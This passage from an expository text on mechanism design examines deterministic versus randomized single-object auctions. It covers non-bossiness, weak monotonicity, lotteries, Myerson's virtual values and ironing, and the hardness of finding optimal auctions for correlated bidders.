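Both payment rules satisfy these limits, so the gap between them can change by at most (b − a) · Δ from a to b. The gap is therefore constant between jumps in the allocation, and it can't jump where the allocation does, so it is constant everywhere if the jumps are isolated. Some monotone functions jump at every rational number, and for these Apt and Heering use a theorem from around 1930 about real functions.

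The same inequality gives a shorter proof that covers every case. If we divide the interval from a to b into 1,000 equal steps and apply the inequality to each one, the gap can change by at most (b − a) · Δ / 1,000 in total. We can use as many steps as we like, so the gap can't change at all. The argument needs every value between a and b to be possible, which is why the payment was not unique when the only values were 10 and 20.

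Uniqueness implies that the second-price rule is the only deterministic DSIC mechanism that always gives the object to the person who values it most, if values can be any number from zero upward, losers pay nothing and nobody receives money. Nisan also applies the uniqueness result to trade between an owner and a buyer. Suppose the owner values the object at 40 and the buyer at 70, and the mechanism trades whenever the buyer's value is higher. The buyer's threshold is 40, so the buyer pays 40. The owner would have sold at any report below 70, so the owner must receive 70, and someone else must supply the remaining 30.

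### Which monotone rules come from scores?

Every sensible scoring rule is monotone, but some monotone rules don't come from scores. *Non-bossy single object auctions* (Mishra and Quadir, 2014) gives an example with two bidders who have positive values. Bidder 1 wins if v_1 ≥ 2v_2, bidder 2 wins if v_2 ≥ v_1, and otherwise nobody wins. The threshold prices are 2v_2 for bidder 1 and v_1 for bidder 2. The two bidders can't both accept their prices at once, so the rule with these prices is DSIC and EPIR.

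Suppose v_2 = 10. If v_1 is 8, bidder 2 wins and pays 8. If v_1 is 15, nobody wins. If v_1 is 25, bidder 1 wins and pays 20. Raising v_1 from 8 to 15 stops the sale to bidder 2, even though bidder 1 loses and pays nothing in both cases. No score can produce this result, because bidder 2's score depends only on v_2. At v_2 = 10, that score would have to beat the zero score for keeping the object when v_1 is 8 and lose to it when v_1 is 15.

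An allocation rule is non-bossy if no bidder can change who else gets the object without changing whether they get it themselves. Mishra and Quadir prove that a monotone rule is non-bossy exactly when it follows a single ranking. The ranking contains every combination of a bidder and a value, such as "bidder 1 at 80", along with "no sale". Each bidder ranks higher at higher values. At each profile of values, the object goes to the bidder who ranks highest, or stays unsold if "no sale" ranks above them all.

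Non-bossiness leads to a ranking. Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 report values of 80, 65 and 40, and bidder 1 wins. If bidder 3 changes their report, either bidder 3 wins or bidder 1 still does. Bidder 2 can't win, because bidder 3 would then have changed the winner while still losing. So bidder 1 at 80 beats bidder 2 at 65 whatever bidder 3 reports. Such comparisons don't depend on the other bidders, and together they form the ranking.

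The ranking can be turned into scores under two further conditions. Each bidder's possible values must include every positive amount up to some limit, which may be infinite. The rule must also be continuous, meaning that if the winner's value rises, a rival's value can rise a little too without changing the winner. Mishra and Quadir show that, under these conditions, the rule is monotone and non-bossy exactly when it maximizes scores and breaks ties in a consistent order.

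How the seller breaks ties matters. If three bidders have values of 10, 10 and 8, a seller might give the object to bidder 1, but switch to bidder 2 when bidder 3's value is 9. The highest value still wins, but bidder 3's value decides the tie between the other two. Inconsistent tie-breaking can even violate monotonicity if a bidder's score doesn't change with their value. Suppose bidder 1's score is always 1 and bidder 2's score is their value. If both values are 1, the scores tie and the seller can choose bidder 1. If v_1 then rises to 2, the scores still tie, and if the seller now chooses bidder 2, bidder 1 loses the object by reporting a higher value.

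### When losers can change the price

Non-bossiness in this sense ignores payments. A second-price auction that breaks ties consistently is therefore non-bossy, even though a loser can change what the winner pays. Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, study bidders who care about each other just enough to break ties between their own equally good reports. For example, a broker who represents two clients in the same auction must get the best result for each, but can choose among equally good bids for one client to help the other.

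Suppose a broker bids for two clients, with values of 80 and 65, in a second-price auction without a reserve. If the broker knows that the second client will lose, bidding 0 for that client leaves their payoff unchanged and reduces the first client's price from 65 to 0. Reporting both values truthfully is therefore no longer an equilibrium. A bidder who wanted to hurt a rival could instead raise the rival's price by bidding just below the rival's value.

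Ruling out this behaviour requires that no bidder can change anyone else's result or payment without changing their own. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the only DSIC and individually rational single-object mechanisms with this property are sequential posted prices, in which the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each one a fixed price until somebody accepts. No such mechanism always sells to the highest-value bidder, and none maximizes revenue in general.

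This protection therefore restricts the choice of mechanism. Mishra and Quadir's weaker condition allows second-price auctions and Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction, but Paes Leme and colleagues question whether it protects against any specific kind of manipulation. It mainly serves to narrow down the possible allocation rules. For example, they report Mukherjee's result that a monotone, non-bossy rule that treats all bidders alike allocates the object as a second-price auction with a reserve does.

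### Why Roberts's theorem doesn't apply

Mishra and Quadir wanted a result for auctions similar to one that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 for collective decisions in general. Roberts considered a group choosing among at least three outcomes, where each member may value each outcome at any amount, positive or negative, and the rule can select any of the outcomes. He showed that the only DSIC rules in this setting are affine maximizers, which give each member a weight and each outcome a fixed bonus, and choose the outcome for which the sum of the weighted values and the bonus is highest.

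For a single object, an affine maximizer is a scoring rule in which each score is a straight-line function of the bidder's value. For example, the scores 2v_1 − 100 and 2v_2 − 200 have weights of 2 and bonuses of −100 and −200. Scores can also be curved. If bidder 1's score is v_1² and bidder 2's is 100v_2, bidder 1's threshold is 10√v_2, which is 40 if bidder 2 reports 16 and 80 if bidder 2 reports 64. With suitable tie-breaking, this rule is monotone, so threshold prices make it DSIC, but no straight-line scores produce the same rule. Mishra and Quadir's exception doesn't maximize scores at all.

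More rules are possible in an auction than in Roberts's setting because bidders can misreport in fewer ways. In Roberts's setting, a member who doesn't get the object might value a sale to bidder 2 at 30 and one to bidder 3 at −500. In an auction without envy, a bidder values every outcome in which they don't get the object at zero, so their private information is a single number, and a rule has to deter only lies about that number.

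*Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) shows that the condition Roberts used in his proof places no restriction on auctions with two or more bidders. The condition requires the choice to stay the same if everyone's value for the chosen outcome rises relative to every alternative. But in an auction there is always an alternative that differs from the chosen outcome for only one bidder. Everyone else is indifferent between the two, so their relative value can't rise. The condition therefore never applies, and even a rule that gives the object to the lowest bidder satisfies it.

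### Weak monotonicity

The condition that does work is weak monotonicity, which DSIC always implies. If a change in one person's values changes the outcome from a to b, their value for b must not have fallen relative to their value for a. Before the change, the person must not prefer b with its payment to a with its payment, and afterwards they must not prefer a to b at those same payments. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves weak monotonicity. For a bidder who goes from losing a single object to winning it, the condition requires only that their value for the object didn't fall, which is the monotonicity condition from the start of this section.

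With more than one object, checking pairs of values may not be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example that can be read as a sale of two identical objects, where a buyer is one of three types.

| Type | Value of one object | Value of two objects | Number received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 75 | 2 |

Every pair of types passes the test. Type B values one object more than type A does, type C values a second object more than type B does (35 against 25), and type C values two objects more than type A does. But no payments make the rule DSIC. If type A pays nothing, one object must cost at least 55, or type A would claim to be type B. The second object must cost at least 25 more, or type B would claim to be type C. Two objects therefore cost at least 80, which is more than they are worth to type C, so type C would claim to be type A.

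A chain of three lies like this needs three different results for the same buyer. A bidder for a single object has only two, winning and losing, so the problem can't arise however few values are possible. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity is also sufficient for deterministic sales of several objects if the buyer's possible values are varied enough, for example if they include every combination in which having more objects is never worse. Their proof does not extend to lotteries over several objects, and they give an example of one that satisfies weak monotonicity but that no payments can make DSIC. Such lotteries must satisfy a stricter condition, cyclic monotonicity, which applies to chains of lies of every length.

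## Why do so many studies leave out lotteries?

Most applications of mechanism design, including pricing, taxation and insurance, consider only deterministic mechanisms. Strausz (2004), in *Deterministic versus Stochastic Mechanisms in Principal–Agent Models*, calls this restriction problematic in itself, because a mechanism that uses lotteries can sometimes do better. For a single object, authors give three main reasons for leaving lotteries out. With lotteries, DSIC and EPIR can be defined in more than one way, bidders must trust the seller to randomize honestly, and the seller earns no extra revenue if values are independent.

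### Paying for a half chance

Suppose a seller faces one buyer, whose value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller offers a half chance of the object for an average charge of 20, or the object for certain at 60, and the buyer may decline both. The half chance is worth v/2 − 20 to the buyer on average, and the sure purchase is worth v − 60. A buyer who cares only about the average therefore declines if v is below 40, takes the half chance if v is between 40 and 80, and buys outright if v is above 80. In the direct version, the buyer reports a value and the seller picks the option that a buyer with that value would choose.

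A seller can collect an average of 20 in different ways. If the seller charges 20 however the coin lands, a buyer who values the object at 70 either gains 50 or loses 20. If the seller charges 40 only when the buyer wins, the same buyer gains either 30 or 0. The buyer's average payoff is 15 in both cases, but only charging on a win protects the buyer from a loss.

Authors disagree about whether the flat charge of 20 satisfies EPIR. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter, averages over the coin at each profile, so the flat charge satisfies EPIR there. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) uses a stricter test. In its auctions, only the winner pays, and never more than the bid, however the coins land.

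With a single object, requiring ex post individual rationality doesn't reduce the seller's revenue. If a bidder wins with probability x and pays p on average, the seller can charge p/x on winning and nothing on losing, as Dobzinski and colleagues do. If the bidder's average payoff is not negative, p is at most v · x, where v is the bidder's value for the object, so p/x is at most v. For example, a bidder who wins with probability ½ and pays 20 on average would pay 40 on winning.

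### Truthful in expectation, or truthful whatever the coin shows

Lotteries also split DSIC into two conditions, and the gap between them is harder to close. A buyer with a value of 79 expects to gain 19.5 from the half chance and 19 from the sure purchase, so a risk-neutral buyer reports truthfully. A risk-averse buyer might accept an average gain 0.5 lower in return for certainty, and would then report 80. For example, if a buyer's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the money gained, a half chance of gaining 39 is worth the same as a sure gain of 9.75. Every such buyer with a value between 66.7 and 80 would report 80.

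A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if reporting honestly maximizes each bidder's average payoff over the mechanism's randomness, whatever the others report. It is *universally truthful* if it picks at random among deterministic mechanisms that are each DSIC, so that no bidder can gain by lying even if they know which mechanism was picked.

The seller can turn this menu into a universally truthful one by tossing a coin to choose between posted prices of 40 and 80. A buyer with a value between 40 and 80 buys half the time, at 40. A buyer with a higher value always buys, at an average price of 60. The chances of buying and the average charges are the same as before, but a buyer with a value of 79 who reports 80 now risks paying 80.

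Such a conversion is always possible with one buyer, but Dobzinski and colleagues show that it can fail with three bidders. Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, give a remedy for any allocation rule that is truthful in expectation. The seller adjusts the payment so that an honest bidder gets the same payoff however the coin lands. The buyer with a value of 79 pays 59.5 on winning and receives 19.5 on losing, so the average payment is still 20. Lying can't raise the average payoff and may add risk, so no risk-averse buyer gains by it. The seller doesn't need to know how risk-averse the buyer is.

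The table shows the payoffs of a buyer with a value of 79. In every row, the buyer's average payoff is 19.5 from reporting honestly and 19 from reporting 80.

| How the seller charges | Honest report | Report of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 either way, or 60 for certainty | 59 or −20 | 19 |
| 40 on winning, or 60 for certainty | 39 or 0 | 19 |
| Coin toss between prices of 40 and 80 | 39 or 0 | 39 or −1 |
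| Insured half chance, or 60 for certainty | 19.5 | 19 |

Dughmi and Peres conclude that risk aversion no longer justifies insisting on universal truthfulness. They concede that the seller may have to pay bidders, which is awkward in a sale. Here the seller pays 19.5 to a buyer who doesn't get the object. Insurance also doesn't deter bidders who enjoy risk from misreporting. And a seller who chose the allocation rule assuming buyers were risk-neutral might want a different rule if they aren't.

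### Trusting the coin

A coin toss is harder to check than the result of a second-price auction, which bidders can verify if the seller publishes the bids. Jarman and Meisner (2017), in *Deterministic Mechanisms, the Revelation Principle, and Ex-Post Constraints*, note that a lottery needs a credible randomization device, which may be implausible or open to manipulation. In the version that charges 20 either way, a seller who falsely announces that the buyer has lost keeps both the money and the object. In the coin toss between two prices, a seller who sees a report of 90 can claim that the price of 80 came up.

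Jarman and Meisner also argue that leaving out lotteries is a matter of consistency. Researchers often choose dominant strategies so that their results won't depend on what bidders believe, but a lottery requires bidders to believe the seller's stated odds. Suppose a buyer with a value of 70 is offered a half chance of winning, with a price of 40 if he wins, but suspects the chance is really 30%. The lottery is then worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 to him on average, less than the 10 he would gain by buying outright at 60, so he reports 80 to get the outright sale.

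This argument is weaker against universally truthful mechanisms. If the seller draws a random price before the buyer reports, reporting truthfully is optimal whatever the odds. The buyer only has to trust that the price didn't depend on the report, which the seller could show by sealing the price in an envelope beforehand.

Outsiders have trouble checking that a lottery was fair. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, describes how German prosecutors in 2012 investigated transplant centres where doctors had exaggerated patients' illnesses to move them up the waiting list. Organ donations fell by about 30% the next year. Walsh later helped to update an international organ-matching scheme, which had to be deterministic so that auditors could check it. Nobody can show that a one-off random decision was fair, and checking repeated decisions may take many runs. Over 400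 sales, a fair coin gives the buyer between 45% and 55% of the wins about 95% of the time. An auditor who accepted that range would, about half the time, also pass a coin that gave the buyer only a 45% chance of winning each sale.

Walsh proposes that participants supply the randomness themselves. If two bidders tie, each submits 0 or 1, and bidder 1 wins if the numbers match. Anyone can check the result afterwards. In the only equilibrium, both bidders choose at random. But neither number is a dominant strategy, because a bidder who learned the other's choice could always win.

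A mechanism can also use other bidders' values in place of a coin flip. *A Foundation of Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2015) considers two bidders with independent values, uniform between 0 and 100 after rescaling. In the lottery, a bidder with a value above 50 beats one with a value below 50, and otherwise each wins with probability ½. The table shows the winner under a deterministic rule that gives each bidder the same chance of winning as the lottery, averaged over the other bidder's value: ¾ for a value above 50 and ¼ for one below.

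| | Bidder 2: 0–25 | 25–50 | 50–75 | 75–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1: 0–25 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 2 |
| 25–50 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 2 |
| 50–75 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
| 75–100 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 1 |

If the lottery was BIC, this rule is BIC with the same payments. It can't be DSIC, though, because it isn't monotone. Against a rival in the lowest quarter, bidder 1 wins with a value of 10 and loses with a value of 30. In *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms*, Chen, He and colleagues (2019) prove that stochastic and deterministic BIC mechanisms are equivalent whenever values are independent and no single value has positive probability. The method needs at least two bidders, since a lone buyer has no rivals whose values could replace the coin.

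### Why one buyer is never worth a lottery

The strongest argument for leaving out lotteries is about revenue, and with one buyer it has a short proof. The menu above is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to choose between posted prices of 40 and 80. A price of 40 sells 60% of the time and earns 24 on average, while a price of 80 sells 20% of the time and earns 16. The menu therefore earns 20 on average, so the seller would do better by always charging 40. The best single price is 50, which earns 25.

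The same reasoning covers every menu. Under DSIC the buyer's chance of winning never falls as the report rises, and by the payment formula the buyer pays for each increase in that chance at the report where it occurs. The seller could produce the same chances of winning and the same average payments by drawing a posted price at random, with the chance of a price at or below v equal to the buyer's chance of winning at v. If even the highest report doesn't win for certain, the remaining probability goes to a price that nobody accepts. The menu's revenue is an average of the revenues from these prices, so at least one of them earns as much as the menu. EPIR also lets the seller give the buyer money, but that only lowers revenue. The argument holds for any distribution of the buyer's value.

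The proof depends on the buyer's payoff being proportional to the chance of winning. Strausz gives an example where it isn't. A principal pays an agent to deliver a quantity, without knowing which of two types the agent is. The first type's costs rise ever more steeply with quantity, while the second type's rise linearly above a quantity of 2. Under the best deterministic contract, both types deliver 2.75 and the principal earns about 7.56. If the principal instead offers the second type slightly less pay and lets a coin toss set the quantity at 2 or 3.33, the first type dislikes the gamble and doesn't choose that contract, and profit rises to 7.58. Better-designed gambles can bring profit arbitrarily close to 8.25.

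In principal-agent models, lotteries can help by separating agents with different attitudes to risk, but risk-neutral bidders for one object have no such differences. Strausz also proves that lotteries don't help in these models if the best deterministic contract gives each type a different quantity, as in most applications. Lotteries can also raise a seller's revenue when there are several goods, even with a single buyer. Chen and colleagues report that the game theorist Robert Aumann found it surprising that they can't do so with one good.

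### Several bidders and virtual values

Myerson let the seller use any Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism in which bidders expect not to lose money, including mechanisms that use lotteries or charge losing bidders. If values are independent, a deterministic mechanism that is dominant-strategy incentive compatible and ex post individually rational still earns the highest expected revenue.

The main tool is the virtual value, which appeared earlier in a version for evenly spaced values. Suppose a seller with one buyer lowers the price from v by a small amount d. Let f(v) be the density of the buyer's value at v and F(v) the probability that it is at most v. The seller gains a sale at about v with probability f(v) · d, but collects d less from a buyer with a higher value, who turns up with probability 1 − F(v). The net gain is f(v) · d multiplied by

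v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

This is the virtual value at v, the extra revenue per extra sale. For a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, it is 2v − 100, which is negative below 50, so the seller stops lowering the price at 50.

Adding up these gains shows that the revenue from a posted price is the average virtual value of the buyers who accept it, counting refusals as zero. With several bidders, each faces a fixed or random price once the others' reports are given, so an auction's average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, less anything the seller gives away to bidders with the lowest values. Myerson proved this for every BIC mechanism when values are independent. Two auctions therefore earn the same on average if they always choose the same winner and leave bidders with the lowest values equally well off, a result known as the revenue equivalence theorem. For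 example, with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 100, first-price and second-price auctions both earn 33.3 on average.

The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep the object if every virtual value is negative. A lottery can't improve on this. For example, tossing a coin between bidders with virtual values of 60 and 40 earns 50 on average, while selling to the first bidder earns 60. In the regular case, where virtual values rise with values, the rule is monotone, so threshold prices make it DSIC and EPIR. The scores 2v_1 − 100 and 2v_2 − 200 from the previous section are virtual values. The argument doesn't hold when values are correlated, and lotteries can then earn more.

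### Ironing

Virtual values sometimes fall as values rise. Suppose two bidders each have an independent value of 40, 50 or 100, with the probabilities shown below. The virtual values follow the earlier formula for finitely many values, where Δ is the gap to the next value.

| Value | Probability | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/2 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 1/4 | 0 | 20 |
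| 100 | 1/4 | 100 | 100 |

If the seller always sold to the highest virtual value, a bidder with a value of 40 would beat one with a value of 50. Bidders with a value of 50 would then report 40. When virtual values fall as values rise, Myerson's solution, known as ironing, replaces them with their weighted average, here (½ × 30 + ¼ × 0) ÷ ¾ = 20.

In general, Myerson plots the running total of virtual values against the share of bidders counted, starting from the lowest value. In this example the total is 15 after half the bidders, still 15 after three quarters, and 40 at the end. The ironed virtual values are the slopes of the highest convex curve that never rises above this plot. The curve goes straight from 0 to 15 over the first three quarters, with a slope of 20, and then rises to 40 with a slope of 100.

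After ironing, bidders with values of 40 and 50 tie. A bidder with a value of 100 beats either one, so the rules below differ only when neither bidder has a value of 100.

| Winner when neither value is 100 | Average revenue | DSIC? |
|---|---|---|
| The lower value | 58.75 (if bidders were honest) | No |
| The higher value | 51.25 | Yes |
| A fair coin decides | 55 | In expectation |
| Always bidder 1 | 55 | Yes |

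Breaking ties with a coin toss or by a fixed order earns the same expected revenue because the tied bidders have the same ironed virtual value. Under the fixed order, bidder 1 pays 40 if bidder 2's value is 40 or 50. Either bidder pays 100 when beating a rival who would otherwise have won.

Myerson's general theorem gives tied bidders equal chances, so strictly speaking it describes a lottery. Giving the object to the lowest-numbered tied bidder removes the randomness without losing revenue. The tie-breaking order can't depend on the values, because favouring the higher value would reduce average revenue to 51.25. In the regular case with continuous values, ties have probability zero, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter.

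### Finitely many values

Myerson assumed continuous values, but bids usually come in whole cents. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, prove the corresponding results for finite sets of independent values. Some deterministic auction always earns as much as any BIC auction, even one with lotteries. It sells to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, if that isn't negative, breaks ties by a fixed rule, and charges the winner the lowest report that would have won. Every revenue-maximizing DSIC auction also earns as much as any BIC auction.

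Giannakopoulos and Hahn treat the problem as a linear program, which maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are each bidder's chance of winning and payment at each profile. Because of an earlier result by Alexey Malakhov and Rakesh Vohra, they need to check only lies to the next value up or down. At the optimum, a bidder is always indifferent between reporting truthfully and reporting the next value down, which fixes the payments. They then choose the winning chances that maximize the average virtual value, subject to monotonicity and the limit of one object.

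A linear expression reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set. With one buyer and values of 40, 50 and 100, the winning chances must satisfy 0 ≤ x(40) ≤ x(50) ≤ x(100) ≤ 1. The corners are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which correspond to no sale and posted prices of 100, 50 and 40, so none of them involves chance. Giannakopoulos and Hahn argue that the same holds with any number of bidders because the inequalities' coefficient matrix is totally unimodular. Every square submatrix has a determinant of −1, 0 or 1, which forces the corners to have whole-number coordinates.

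With three or more bidders, the corners of the set of truthful rules can't all be deterministic in general. If they were, every lottery that is truthful in expectation would be a mixture of deterministic DSIC rules, and the three-bidder example of Dobzinski and colleagues isn't such a mixture. The conclusion still holds because Giannakopoulos and Hahn also give an argument that doesn't use the corners. No auction, with or without lotteries, can earn more on average than the expected highest nonnegative ironed virtual value. Selling to the bidder with that value, with ties broken in a fixed order, achieves this limit and is automatically monotone.

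### Convenience, fairness and other goals

Deterministic mechanisms are easier to run, but the best one can be harder to compute. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* shows that allowing randomization avoids this difficulty. With three bidders and three possible values each, there are about 18 quadrillion deterministic allocation rules, whereas a linear program that allows lotteries needs variables for only 81 winning probabilities and 81 payments. For a single object, this matters mainly when bidders' values are correlated, because virtual values give the best rule directly when those values are independent.

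A fixed order can also be unfair. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) notes that bidders whom the seller approaches earlier tend to have an advantage. In the ironing example, the two bidders look identical to the seller, yet bidder 1 has an average payoff of 13.1 and bidder 2 has zero, because bidder 2 wins only with a value of 100 and then pays 100. Breaking ties with a fair coin gives each bidder an average payoff of 6.6 without reducing the seller's revenue. A seller who holds many sales could instead alternate which bidder comes first, but in a single sale, treating tied bidders equally requires either a random choice or no sale.

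Other goals can favour lotteries even with one buyer. Suppose the buyer values the object at 10 or 30 with equal probability, and a public agency wants as much welfare as possible while earning at least 12 on average. If the agency charges 10, it always sells but earns only 10. To earn at least 12 with a single fixed price, it must charge more than the low-value buyer will pay, so average welfare is 15. If the agency instead charges 10 with probability 0.6 and 30 otherwise, it earns 12 on average and average welfare rises to 18.

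The gain comes from mixing two prices, and Liu and colleagues point out that a mixture of deterministic auctions is generally not deterministic. They also show that such mixing is unnecessary if values are continuous, independent and regular, because deterministic DSIC auctions can then achieve every Pareto-optimal combination of revenue and welfare that BIC auctions can, even with lotteries.

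## What does a seller lose by ruling out lotteries?

With independent values, a revenue-maximizing seller loses nothing by ruling out lotteries, because selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value already earns as much as any lottery can. With correlated values, the loss depends on the number of bidders and on whether the mechanism must satisfy ex post individual rationality. Without that constraint, Crémer and McLean's side payments can often collect the full surplus without a lottery.

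When a mechanism must satisfy both DSIC and EPIR, the fair comparison is between deterministic auctions and lotteries that are truthful in expectation and never charge the winner more than their report. A seller with goals other than revenue, such as giving every bidder the same chance, can lose by ruling out lotteries even when values are independent.

### Two bidders and one random number

Dobzinski and colleagues show that with two bidders the seller can turn any such lottery into a random choice among deterministic auctions. Let x_1 and x_2 be the bidders' chances of winning at the reported profile. The seller draws a single number r uniformly between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 wins if r is at most x_1, and bidder 2 wins if r is above 1 − x_2. Because x_1 and x_2 sum to at most 1, the bidders never both win.

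For a fixed r, a bidder 1 who wins still wins after raising their report, because bidder 1's chance of winning the lottery never falls as their report rises. The same holds for bidder 2. Each r therefore gives a monotone deterministic rule, and charging threshold prices makes it DSIC and EPIR. The lottery's revenue is an average over these auctions, so at least one of them earns at least as much. The argument also holds when the bidders' values are correlated. For the fair-coin rule in the ironing example, any r up to ½ gives the auction in which bidder 1 wins every tie.

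The method does not work with a third bidder. Bidder 1's winning numbers start at 0 and bidder 2's end at 1, whatever the reports. Bidder 3's would have to lie in between, for instance just above x_1. But x_1 can change with bidder 3's report, so raising that report could shift bidder 3's range away from r and make bidder 3 lose.

### Colouring the profiles

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos treat a deterministic auction as a colouring of value profiles, with one colour for each bidder and one for no sale. By monotonicity, if a profile has a bidder's colour, so must every profile that differs only in a higher value for that bidder. The seller wants the permitted colouring that earns the most.

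With two bidders, this reduces to adding up weights. Each profile has a weight for each bidder, equal to the extra average revenue from lowering that bidder's price far enough to sell to them at that profile, or zero if lowering the price doesn't raise revenue. In the earlier example, values are 10 or 20 and match 80% of the time. If bidder 2 reports 10, a price of 20 for bidder 1 earns 20 × 0.1 = 2 on average, and a price of 10 earns 10 × 0.5 = 5. The profile (20, 10) therefore has a weight of 2 for bidder 1, and (10, 10) has a weight of 5 − 2 = 3. If bidder 2 reports 20, a price of 20 earns 8 and a price of 10 earns only 5, so (10, 20) has a weight of 0 for bidder 1.

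| Profile | Probability | Weight for bidder 1 | Weight for bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| (10, 20) | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| (20, 10) | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| (20, 20) | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |

The weights add up to 26, but the seller can't collect them all, because two choices conflict if the bidders' colours would spread to the same profile. The seller has to give up weights of 3 at (10, 10) and 8 at (20, 20), which leaves 15. This is the same limit we found earlier by a direct argument.

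In general, the seller's problem can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each bidder at each profile and a line between any two dots that conflict. The seller needs the heaviest set of dots with no lines between them, called a maximum-weight independent set. With two bidders, every line runs from a dot of bidder 1's to a dot of bidder 2's, so standard network-flow methods solve the problem quickly, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of possible profiles. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos also found that the best auction for two bidders need not be an ascending one, which disproved a conjecture by Amir Ronen and Amin Saberi.

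### Three bidders and a sale that has to go

With three bidders, a lottery can earn more than any deterministic auction. Dobzinski and colleagues gave an example with a gap of about 0.1%. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kyropoulou (2016), in *Limitations of deterministic auction design for correlated bidders*, found a simpler example in which the best deterministic auction earns at most 13/14 (about 92.9%) of what the best lottery earns.

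The main tool is a rare profile called a blocker. Suppose all three bidders have values of about 100 at some fairly likely profile. The blocker is a thousand times less likely and differs only in bidder 1's value, which is a thousand times higher. Selling to bidder 1 at the blocker for the full value contributes as much expected revenue as a sale at the likely profile. But if bidder 1 also wins at the likely profile, the price at the blocker drops to about 100, and the seller loses nearly all of that revenue. The seller does better to sell to bidder 1 at the blocker and to another bidder at the likely profile.

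The example has seven likely profiles, each with a blocker that rules out one bidder. Some very rare profiles link the likely ones. The table shows four of the likely profiles and their links, with values rescaled for readability, since only their order matters.

| Profile | Values of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Type | Winner if bidder 1 wins at U | Lottery: half a chance each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100, 100, 100 | Likely, bidder 3 ruled out | Bidder 1 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
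| A | 109, 100, 100 | Link | Bidder 1 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
| B | 109, 92, 100 | Likely, bidder 1 ruled out | Bidder 3 | Bidders 2 and 3 |
| C | 109, 92, 104 | Link | Bidder 3 | Bidders 1 and 3 |
| D | 106, 92, 104 | Likely, bidder 3 ruled out | Bidder 2 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
| E | 106, 96, 104 | Link | Bidder 2 | Bidders 2 and 3 |
| F | 106, 96, 100 | Likely, bidder 1 ruled out | Nobody | Bidders 2 and 3 |
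| G | 106, 100, 100 | Link | Bidder 1 | Bidders 1 and 2 |

Suppose bidder 1 wins at U. By monotonicity, bidder 1 also wins at A and G, where only bidder 1's value is higher. Bidder 2 can't win at B, because they would then also win at A, so bidder 3 must win at B. Bidder 3 then wins at C as well. That prevents bidder 1 from winning at D, so bidder 2 wins at D and E. No bidder can win at F. If bidder 3 did, they would also win at E, where bidder 2 wins. If bidder 2 did, they would also win at G, where bidder 1 wins. The blocker rules out bidder 1.

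If bidder 2 wins at U instead, the other three likely profiles form a mirror image of this chain, and the object goes unsold at one of them. If nobody wins at U, the seller loses the sale at U. A deterministic auction therefore sells at no more than six of the seven likely profiles. Each sale at a likely profile or a blocker brings in about the same average revenue, so the total is at most 7 + 6 = 13 units.

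At each profile, the lottery in the last column gives two bidders an equal chance of winning. Neighbouring rows differ in only one bidder's value, and that bidder's chance never falls as the value rises, so the lottery is truthful in expectation. It sells at all seven likely profiles and all seven blockers, for 14 units.

### Why the smaller search is harder

Chains like this one also make the best deterministic auction hard to find. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos proved that with three bidders the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. Even getting within 0.05% of the best revenue is NP-hard. Caragiannis and colleagues raised that figure to 1/64, about 1.6%.

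Their proof translates a logic puzzle into an auction. The puzzle has m clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables, and a clause holds if at least one of its variables has the right setting. For each variable there is a profile at which the seller can sell to bidder 2, which stands for "true", or to bidder 3, which stands for "false". Each clause becomes a chain with three likely profiles, and the seller can sell at all three only if the clause holds. In suitable units, the best revenue is about 7m plus the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the clauses can hold at once from puzzles in which only about 7/8 of them can, so it is also NP-hard to tell a best revenue of about 8m from one of about 7⅞m, a ratio of 63/64.

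The best lottery is much easier to find than the best deterministic auction, even though there are more lotteries to choose from. Dobzinski and colleagues find it by solving a linear program, in time polynomial in the number of possible profiles. The program must also include profiles that never occur but that one bidder could produce by lying. With three bidders and 100 possible profiles, that makes at most 3 × 100² = 30,000 profiles. Finding the best deterministic auction is hard because each bidder's chance of winning must be exactly 0 or 1.

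### Lookahead auctions

A seller who can't find the best auction can still guarantee a share of the best auction's revenue by using the lookahead auction, which Ronen proposed in 2001. The seller uses the other bidders' reports to work out how the highest bidder's value is distributed, given that it is the highest, then offers that bidder the most profitable price for that distribution. If the bidder's value is below the price, nobody gets the object.

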